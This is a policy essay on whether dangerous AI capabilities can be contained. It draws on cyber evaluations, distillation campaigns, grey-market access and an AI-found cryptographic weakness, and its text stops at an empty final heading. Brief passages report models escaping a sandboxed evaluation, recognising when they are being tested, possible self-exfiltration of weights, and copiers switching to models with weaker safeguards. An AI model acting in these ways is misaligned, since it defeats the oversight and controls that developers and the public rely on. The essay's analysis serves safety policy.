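# Whether Dangerous AI Capabilities Can Be Kept from Spreading, and What Waiting for Evidence Means for Public Warnings

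## What does it mean to contain an AI capability?

Containing an AI capability means keeping it from everyone except the people its developer or a government has chosen to have it. A capability is something a model can do when a competent person uses it, whether or not the developer permits that use. Writing a sonnet is a capability, though hardly anybody wants to contain it. Finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software and turning it into a working attack is also a capability, and containing it is a current problem because the most capable models of 2026 (the "frontier" models) can do much of that work unaided. Containment is also a problem because a developer that shows its model can do such a thing shows every other developer that it can be done.

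### Weights, and who holds them

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished file costs next to nothing, and anyone who has it can run the model or train it further, including to remove restraints the developer built in.

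With a closed model, the developer keeps the model file and customers send requests to a service. The developer can watch the traffic, ban a user, patch a weakness or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model they never hold, and some open releases include the training code and data, but the distinction that matters for containment is whether the public can download the model. People often call downloadable models "open source", although most come without the training data or code, so outsiders can run and alter them but could not rebuild them.

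A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem, even though three of the framework's eight authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that there is "no undo button". OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from a single hosting site, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The site could delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues think such a deletion hinders many casual misusers, but a motivated one will find the file elsewhere or already have it saved.

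Open release still has benefits. Researchers need model weights for some kinds of safety work, hospitals can run a model without sending patient data elsewhere, and security teams can adapt one to their own networks. Bengio and colleagues say these benefits may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Containment is a serious option only for models with dangerous capabilities, so someone first has to find out whether a model has them.

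### How testers establish a capability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber capabilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst with no security training could do to ones that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. The second is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across roughly 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

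In April 2026 AISI ran these tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too powerful for general release, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

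A result like this is a lower bound on what the model can do. Its performance was still rising when it reached AISI's limit on computation. It failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", but AISI cautioned against reading much into that because the model got stuck on the ordinary office-network part rather than on the industrial equipment the range was meant to test. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that putting an upper bound on what an AI can do is not currently feasible. Models have also got better at telling a test from real use, so a capability can stay hidden until after release.

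Real networks, on the other hand, are harder to attack than the ranges, so the same test can understate the model's ability and still overstate the danger. The ranges have no human defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, and the attack starts from inside the network. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

How dangerous a skill is depends on who has it and what else they would need to cause harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." Biology shows why the pathway matters. In one study CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a piece of virus work, compared with non-experts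 who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones. An attack on a computer network has no equivalent of the wet lab. Most of the recent evidence on containment comes from cyber, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields.

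### What can spread

Suppose a company announces that its model can take over a corporate network. Three things might then spread beyond the company: the knowledge that this is possible, the method for producing such a model, and the model itself.

Announcing an AI capability reveals that it is possible. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), a philosopher's catalogue of ways true information can do harm, calls this an idea hazard, meaning that a general idea creates a risk even without the details. Bostrom's example was the nuclear bomb, where simply showing that one could be built made it more likely that somebody else would try and succeed. Only silence before the announcement can contain this kind of knowledge. Clumsy suppression can make things worse, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is worth having. Unlike locking up a file, silence also keeps the news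 from the people who would have to defend themselves.

The method consists of training techniques, data and know-how, which people in the field call algorithmic secrets. The tools for containing it are secrecy law, limits on publication and security against theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites classified information, the US Invention Secrecy Act and export controls on weapons technology as possible precedents, and suggests that companies probably neglect protecting these secrets more than they neglect protecting weights. The secrets are also hard to protect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that an algorithmic secret is often a small piece of knowledge. An engineer who changes employers can take one along without copying anything.

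The working model is a file of weights, and its developer can control access to it. The developer decides whether to publish the model, who may use it and what they may do with it, and guards it against theft. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to protect them from unauthorised access, release or theft. As of December 2025 there was no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights, though Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers. These controls are the firmest available while they hold, but few options remain if they fail. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if only a limited group has received the weights, authorities might still stop them from spreading further, but would find it extremely difficult to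 verify that nobody had made another copy. If the weights are public and the model can run on an unmonitored cluster of machines, preventing its use could become effectively impossible.

Even perfect control over all of this would not contain the capability permanently, because other developers can build it independently. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between restricting the frontier and restricting a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, two aims that people tend to confuse. The frontier keeps getting more expensive to reach, but the cost of reaching any fixed level falls steeply once somebody has reached it. She writes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Fears about misuse nearly always concern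 a fixed level. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling how systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

So for most capabilities, containment probably means delay. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which the world knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

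### Keeping a running model in its box

Engineers also use "containment" to mean keeping a running model inside a sealed test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had got out of their isolated environment.

Either problem can occur without the other. If a model breaks out of its test environment but its weights stay where they were, nobody new gains the capability. Thieves can also steal the weights of a model that has never disobeyed anyone, and the theft is dangerous because every copy may still do exactly what its user asks. Both problems would occur at once if a model copied its own weights to outside machines. The EU's code of practice for AI developers already calls for them to guard against this, which is known as self-exfiltration. Unless that happens, a leaky test environment is evidence about a developer's safety engineering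 but little evidence about how fast capabilities spread.

### Three ways to wait and see

"Wait and see" is the view that costly action should wait until there is more evidence of danger. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. "Wait and see" covers several more specific views, though, and an argument for one can be a poor argument for another.

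The case for governments waiting to regulate rests on how burdensome drastic measures are. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* draws a comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, which has taken decades of diplomacy, a treaty, an inspectorate and at times military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck once they are out. On this view, more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification. That seems right as far as it goes, but it does not tell a developer what to do now with a particular model.

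Waiting to restrict a model means releasing it unless there is good evidence that it is dangerous. A developer can release a restricted model later but cannot take back published weights, so restricting first has what economists call option value. The drawback is that researchers and defenders go without the model in the meantime. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight developer should set its alarm thresholds lower than a closed one, because it cannot correct a mistake after release. In 2025, several companies added safeguards without proof either way when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Özcan and colleagues reject the inference that open-weight models must be safe because no catastrophe has followed yet.

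Waiting to warn means saying nothing in public until the evidence is firm. AISI did not wait to learn whether Mythos Preview could beat a well-defended network. In its April post, it left that question open but still told organisations to apply security updates, tighten access controls and keep proper logs, which would be sound advice even if the model had turned out to be harmless. A warning is far less of a burden than a statute, but it can still be a false alarm, and it can draw attackers' attention to a weakness they had overlooked.

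People hold these positions separately. Toner thinks trying indefinitely to stop the spread would be ineffective and oppressive, and she also wants large defensive projects to start immediately.

### Why the speed of spread matters for all three

Some arithmetic shows how the questions depend on one another. Let $G$ be the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its general availability, $E$ the time it takes to gather the evidence a decision-maker insists on, and $D$ the time it takes to put defences in place. Someone who waits for the evidence and only then begins to prepare will be ready in time only if

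$$E + D \le G.$$

For cyber, AISI's July 2026 comparison put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, which is a short time to fix the security of a hospital or a water company, even if $E$ is zero. Starting the defences while the evidence is still coming in loosens the condition to $D \le G$. Forecasting the capability some time $F$ before anyone demonstrates it loosens the condition further, to $D \le G + F$. Toner's two suggestions for lengthening the buffer, modest release delays and better forecasts, would raise $G$ and $F$ respectively. In biology, a short $G$ need not be as alarming, because someone who has the model still needs time to acquire materials and laboratory skill before they can do harm.

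The problem with $E$ is that the most convincing evidence, attacks by people who obtained the capability freely, can only appear once the capability is freely available. Until then, the evidence consists of test scores from simulated networks that nobody is defending, for models whose limits nobody can measure. A government that insists on evidence from the field has in effect decided to act after containment has ended. That can be reasonable if the likely harm is small and recoverable, but it is a very bad decision otherwise. A public warning early enough to be useful will have to rest on the weaker evidence, and it will sound uncertain because that evidence is uncertain. Every rival developer will also learn from it that the capability is achievable, which may shorten $G$.

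## Does knowing that a capability exists help others to reproduce it?

Knowing that a capability exists does seem to help others reproduce it, mainly by persuading people who already have the means that the attempt is worth making. It helps much less when they lack equipment or skill. To see why, suppose a rival developer is deciding whether to start a project that would cost $C$ and be worth $V$ if it succeeded, and puts the chance of success at $p$. Ignoring risk aversion, the project is worth starting if

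$$pV > C.$$

A public demonstration can change every term. It raises $p$ by showing that the capability is possible. It can raise $V$, or at least investors' and engineers' estimates of $V$, which brings in money and talent. It can also lower $C$ by showing the rival where to look. Suppose the project costs 50 million dollars and success would be worth a billion. A rival who puts $p$ at 2% expects to get back 20 million and stays out. If a demonstration raises $p$ to 50% without revealing anything about the method, the expected return rises to 500 million.

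The news makes little difference to a rival who was already convinced that the capability was possible, or to one who can't raise 50 million dollars and so can't proceed whatever the value of $p$.

Bostrom distinguishes the idea hazard from the data hazard, where the details themselves are dangerous, as with a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a bomb. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out the importance of something already public. In one documented case, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda then set up a programme. The warnings had given it a reason to try, but it was short of trained people and, as far as anyone knows, never produced a usable weapon.

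### What Hiroshima revealed

The atomic bomb is the standard example of an idea hazard, but the evidence is mixed. The best evidence in favour comes from ten German scientists whom the British held in a country house and secretly recorded. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg doubted it, and that evening he greatly overestimated the uranium needed for a bomb. About a week later he gave his colleagues a lecture with a roughly correct theory of the bomb. Newspaper reports had helped him a little, but he had known most of the physics for years.

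The Soviet case is harder to interpret because Moscow also had information about how the bomb was made. Spies had been sending it details of the British and American work since 1941, so Stalin's government already knew before Hiroshima that a bomb was plausible. The project became a higher priority in August 1945, and within two weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had put his security chief, Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Six days after Hiroshima, the US government published an official account, the Smyth Report, which described the ways of making bomb material that had worked. Even the earlier secrecy had been informative. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped carrying research on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a Soviet bomb.

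The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi replied to this line of argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed American bomb designers. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. They argued that if written knowledge were enough, each later programme should have been quicker than the first, but most were slower. The Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Soviet scientists had a description of its design from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years after Hiroshima to test their own. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, with a team that included Los Alamos veterans. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that each country had to partly reinvent the weapon, and that if designers stopped practising,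 the world might to some extent lose the ability to make one.

The time each country took is only a rough measure of the skill required, though, because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors, and postwar Britain was short of money. These dates also don't show how long either country would have taken without knowing that a bomb was possible. The nuclear record suggests only that proof of feasibility can lead a country to start or enlarge a programme, and that years of work remain after that. How many years depends on how much skill and heavy equipment the work requires, which varies a lot among AI capabilities.

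### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far the largest language model of its kind, in May 2020. It described the method in a paper but did not release the weights. Ben Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces what followed through case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. A successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 came only after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B, which was about equally good. Researchers needed approval to download it. In November 2022 Cottier was still 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available online for anyone to download.

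Cottier estimated that the computing for the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. With experiments and failed runs included, he put the totals at $49 million and $6 million. GPT-3's core team had 25 people, and OPT-175B's had 11. Better knowledge may explain little of the saving, because Meta's chips could be up to six times more efficient than OpenAI's, and that alone might account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. But Cottier also thinks that published insights and free software made the job technically easier.

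Computing power was the main obstacle in these cases, followed by a shortage of engineers with the right experience. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that sped imitators up most, ahead of donated computing and open-source training tools. Publicity seems to have mattered most to developers such as DeepMind and Google, which already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they were held up mainly because they had not grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improved with size. In the terms used above, they could easily afford $C$ but had underestimated $p$ or $V$. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organisational push, although the company had already begun scaling up its models. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, badly wanted to copy GPT-3 and had the paper, but even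 with free use of a cloud company's chips it never had enough computing power and had to settle for a much smaller model.

The study can't really show how much of this was due to knowing the result and how much to reading the method. Cottier guesses that without the published papers it would have taken another six months for anyone else to discover either a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. That estimate compares a world in which OpenAI published both the result and the method with one in which it published neither. With GPT-3 the two are hard to separate even in principle, because the paper's main lesson was that a familiar kind of model gets much better when you make it much bigger, so anyone who knew the result and the model's size knew most of the method.

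Excitement about GPT-3 took off some time after the paper appeared, when outsiders with access to OpenAI's service began posting what the model could do. The method was already public by then, so the demonstrations must have added something, which suggests that knowing the result mattered. But Cottier was very unsure whether the excitement changed what the leading labs did. His cases are also all projects that ended in a model, so they provide no evidence about people who heard the news and never started.

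Holding back a paper delays both the news that a capability exists and the details of how to reproduce it. Cottier, of Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, and that both waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thinks each delay probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not work out by how much.

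### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

A later case is a better test, because the developer announced the result but withheld most of the method. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to reason. It published a few examples of the model's reasoning but hid the rest from users, partly for competitive reasons.

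DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed a preview of a similar model on 20 November, 69 days later. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of the finished model, R1, and a paper describing the training method. That was 130 days after the o1 preview and 46 days after the full o1. On the 2024 problems from a hard American school mathematics contest, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1. Developers imitating GPT-3 had needed 23 months to reach the same stage.

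Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much of this speed it owed to OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek had plenty of its own work to build on. It had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, and it finished a strong base model that December. The method also turned out to be fairly simple. DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a program could check and rewarded it for getting them right. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek denied copying o1's reasoning, which would have been difficult anyway while OpenAI was hiding it, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included text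 from OpenAI's models.

Two other Chinese companies also released reasoning models, Alibaba in November 2024 and Moonshot on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. All three releases came within a little over four months of OpenAI's announcement. The announcement may have prompted them, or the companies may have already been close to the idea when OpenAI got there first. Most likely both are partly true, and teams that already had everything they needed learned from the announcement which of several promising directions deserved their effort. They would have needed very little persuasion, given that DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned its base model into R1 at about $294,000.

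### Cryptographic discoveries and the attempt to withhold them

Late in 2026, AI companies and the US government began trying to keep a piece of knowledge itself from spreading. Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a good enough idea can weaken a system that millions of people use. Governments were already planning to replace much of today's cryptography with "post-quantum" algorithms. These use different mathematics, and the US standards agency, NIST, chose them to withstand future quantum computers.

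Earlier in the year, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly explained two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other works against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), experts had studied HAWK for two years before the model found the flaw in about 60 hours of largely independent work, and HAWK's designers then withdrew it from NIST's process. Publishing the HAWK attack was safe enough because nobody was relying on the scheme.

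*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies warned of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in a joint statement that their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

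The secret lasted for months while only the companies and the government knew of it. VandeHei dates their private conversations to the summer. Five days after the public warning, the New York Times named the affected method as elliptic curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and cryptocurrency wallets. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the newspaper's account, which limits the flaw to a "weaker version" of the method and does not establish how severe it is.

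### What a warning reveals without the details

An attentive reader might have guessed at elliptic curves before the newspaper named them. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe any of these as broken, and that none is approved for US national security systems anyway, so the list did not prove anything. But the agency also accepted larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, naming 3,072-bit RSA, and left the post-quantum standards alone. Anthropic and OpenAI then added that the fault lay in the underlying mathematics and was unrelated to papers on post-quantum cryptography that Anthropic had just published. Each reassurance of this kind leaves fewer possibilities to consider. Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography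 statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) complains that the companies said who had made the discoveries but almost nothing about what they were. That is fair, but a specialist could learn more from the statement than a layman could.

Still, the target was probably the least useful detail disclosed. Elliptic curves have been an obvious target for code-breakers for decades, and mathematicians had attacked them all that time without finding this weakness. It was more useful to learn that a weakness existed and that an AI model of late 2026 could find it. This is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and the agencies and companies disclosed it in full because they could hardly have warned anyone otherwise.

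Silence had already led some people to suspect the same thing. In October Birch pointed out that a list of 376 mathematical papers released by OpenAI included none on cryptography. This reasoning was much like Flyorov's in 1942, but it was shaky. On 28 November the mathematician Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, considered the same rumours and gave a reason to suspect that the labs were not withholding a breakthrough. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk came from people misreading a prediction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A foreign intelligence service could not have learned much from these rumours, whereas an official warning carrying the NSA's name is far better evidence.

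The withheld dates might help show whether such evidence speeds up a rival. Tangermann relays that Anthropic knew of the weakness by October at the latest and that OpenAI "replicated" it in November. If OpenAI's researchers had heard that there was something to find, this would be an example of an idea hazard, with a delay of perhaps a month or two. If they had heard nothing, two labs with similar models found the same flaw independently, and secrecy about the result would have made no difference. The companies' word "separately" fits the second explanation better but does not exclude the first. Neither explanation is encouraging for containment, but both labs were using unreleased frontier models, so neither shows that anyone could repeat the work with a weaker one.

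The barrier that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, the need for tacit knowledge, is also likely to be weak for a mathematical attack, which is mostly explicit knowledge. Once somebody has written the attack down, a competent stranger can follow it without years of apprenticeship and needs only the computing power to carry it out. So it makes sense to guard the method closely even after the result is public.

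This secrecy harms defenders less than secrecy about an ordinary software bug, which they need to understand to fix. An operator can replace elliptic curves with a post-quantum algorithm without knowing what is wrong with the curves. But the replacement takes time. A presidential order from June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish migrating, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. The NSA says adversaries are already storing encrypted traffic to read later. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

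### Restricting the research itself

The US government seems to want to control more than publication. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this line of work, partly because it feared China would steal it. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who say the NSA is considering sweeping restrictions. These could include security clearances for researchers and a first look at findings for the government, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026). Constantin also relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work, though VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports the agency's denial that it is slowing AI down. The NSA says it is collaborating with the labs, which is compatible with having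 asked them to stop one kind of research.

On 8 December Anthropic went further and barred all its customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption (CBS News, *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*; Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The ban presumably covers academic cryptographers, and it does not apply to other companies' models.

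In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026), companies and independent experts say that controls on research would damage national security. Anthropic and OpenAI give the main reasons: cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, early discovery gives defenders time to act, and slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They take the last argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. Both companies have a commercial interest in making these arguments, and the last one is strongest when an adversary has equally good models. A pause could delay an adversary that is some months behind, or that would rather steal the work than do it.

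A pause would achieve less now than it would have in the summer, because since the warning of 2 December it can protect only the details and whatever the labs have not yet found. If the labs had never looked, no announcement would have encouraged others to look. But there would also have been no warning, and whoever next trained a good enough model could still have found the flaw.

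## By what routes does a capability reach other actors?

Even if Anthropic and OpenAI keep the details of a cryptographic weakness secret, they can't stop another company from training a model that finds it again. Building a comparable model is usually the slowest way to get a capability that somebody else already has, and the hardest to block. A rival can get there faster by training its model on a better model's answers or by stealing the better model's weights. Someone who only wants to use the capability can buy access through a middleman, or wait until a developer publishes a model that has it. Each route needs a different control, and the developer that first had the capability has only some of those controls.

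### Independent development gets cheaper

The cost of the computing power, or "compute", needed to train a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. AI chips were doubling in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the compute needed for that test every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost roughly every six and a half months. Over four years, that gives a 160-fold fall, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

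Pilz and colleagues describe the process with two functions. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ operations at current hardware prices, and current algorithms turn those operations into performance $p$:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

When either function improves, a developer can reach a fixed $p$ with a smaller $i$, so more developers can reach it. This is the access effect. Every developer also gets a higher $p$ from the same $i$, which is the performance effect. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced both ideas and applied them to training data. Cheaper training benefits the company that spends the most as well as its imitators, so that company stays ahead and discovers new capabilities first, while older ones spread to others. In practice, the leaders have also raised their spending faster than everyone else. They lose their advantage only where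 performance has a ceiling, as with reading handwritten digits, which programs have done almost perfectly since the early 2000s.

A lead of this kind does little by itself to contain a dangerous capability. If last year's model can break into a hospital network, this year's better model protects the hospital only if somebody uses it to fix the software before an attacker gets in. Pilz and colleagues think that could work in cybersecurity, but they are less hopeful about biotechnology, where attackers might keep the advantage even if defenders have better models.

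Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a recent but contested example of cheaper development. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* says changes in architecture, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as the previous generation. But according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had trained on the outputs of an American model and had access to Nvidia chips under US export controls.

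Those chip controls are the main check on independent development. They make a capability more expensive for a rival to reach, but falling costs gradually cancel the increase. If costs halved every six and a half months, as they did for sorting photographs, quadrupling what a rival pays for compute would delay it by thirteen months. The rate may well be different for language models, and the estimate holds only if the rival can still get chips at some price.

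### Distillation, and the dispute over who did it

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student gets much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the cost. Developers often do this with their own models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which the teacher's owner has not agreed to.

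Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of adversarial distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to make nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Much of the effort was aimed at getting Claude to write out its reasoning, since a student model can learn from the steps as well as the answer.

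Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The US government largely agrees with Anthropic. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

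The claims about particular models are less well supported. Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, to improve K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Anthropic's September account partly supports Kratsios. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of large-scale distillation but says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, which are a step below Fable.

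Anthropic sells the product in question and has asked the US government to penalise the companies it accuses, so it is hardly neutral. But it is also one of the few parties that can see the traffic, and I expect its basic claim of large-scale copying to be correct.

Traffic counts don't show how much weaker the student models would have been without the copying, and the same evidence is missing for DeepSeek's R1.

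It is also unclear how well distillation transfers dangerous skills. When AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on turning known browser flaws into attacks, it scored 32%, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a student model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of that work. But Anthropic says its experiments show that a distilled model can move closer to dangerous cyber and biological capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. These accounts could both be true if the filters slow the transfer without preventing it. Three months later, K3's successor was substantially better at writing attacks.

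The developer of the teacher model controls this route by detecting the campaigns, banning the accounts and making the answers less useful to copy. Claude, for instance, now gives a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text. Copiers tend to respond by switching accounts or models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to another. Zhipu, which helped write the open-weight risk framework under its international name, Z.AI, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the general public can't use.

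Kratsios has argued that this route will narrow. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves. That seems more plausible for a company's next model than for one it has already trained.

### Buying access through a middleman

People can use a capability without owning a model that has it. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a grey market supplies it there. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the supply chain. Some firms register accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or handle payment. "Transfer stations" pass customers' requests on to Anthropic while hiding where they came from. Customers include professors, students and hobbyists, who may pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. The transfer stations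 can afford these discounts partly because they exploit free trial credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that want them for distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of those customers, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person.

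Resold access has also been used for biology. Anthropic found a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research at a laboratory associated with a state, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic's filters let it through because the work was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

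The obvious control is to check customers' identities, and Anthropic demands identification when an account looks suspicious. Uren doubts that this will help much, because intermediaries forge documents and, if that fails, travel to poor countries to recruit real people who will pass the check in person. Still, bought access is a weaker form of spread than the others. The developer's safeguards still apply to each request, and the customer loses the capability when the developer closes the account, at least until they find another seller.

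### Stolen and leaked weights

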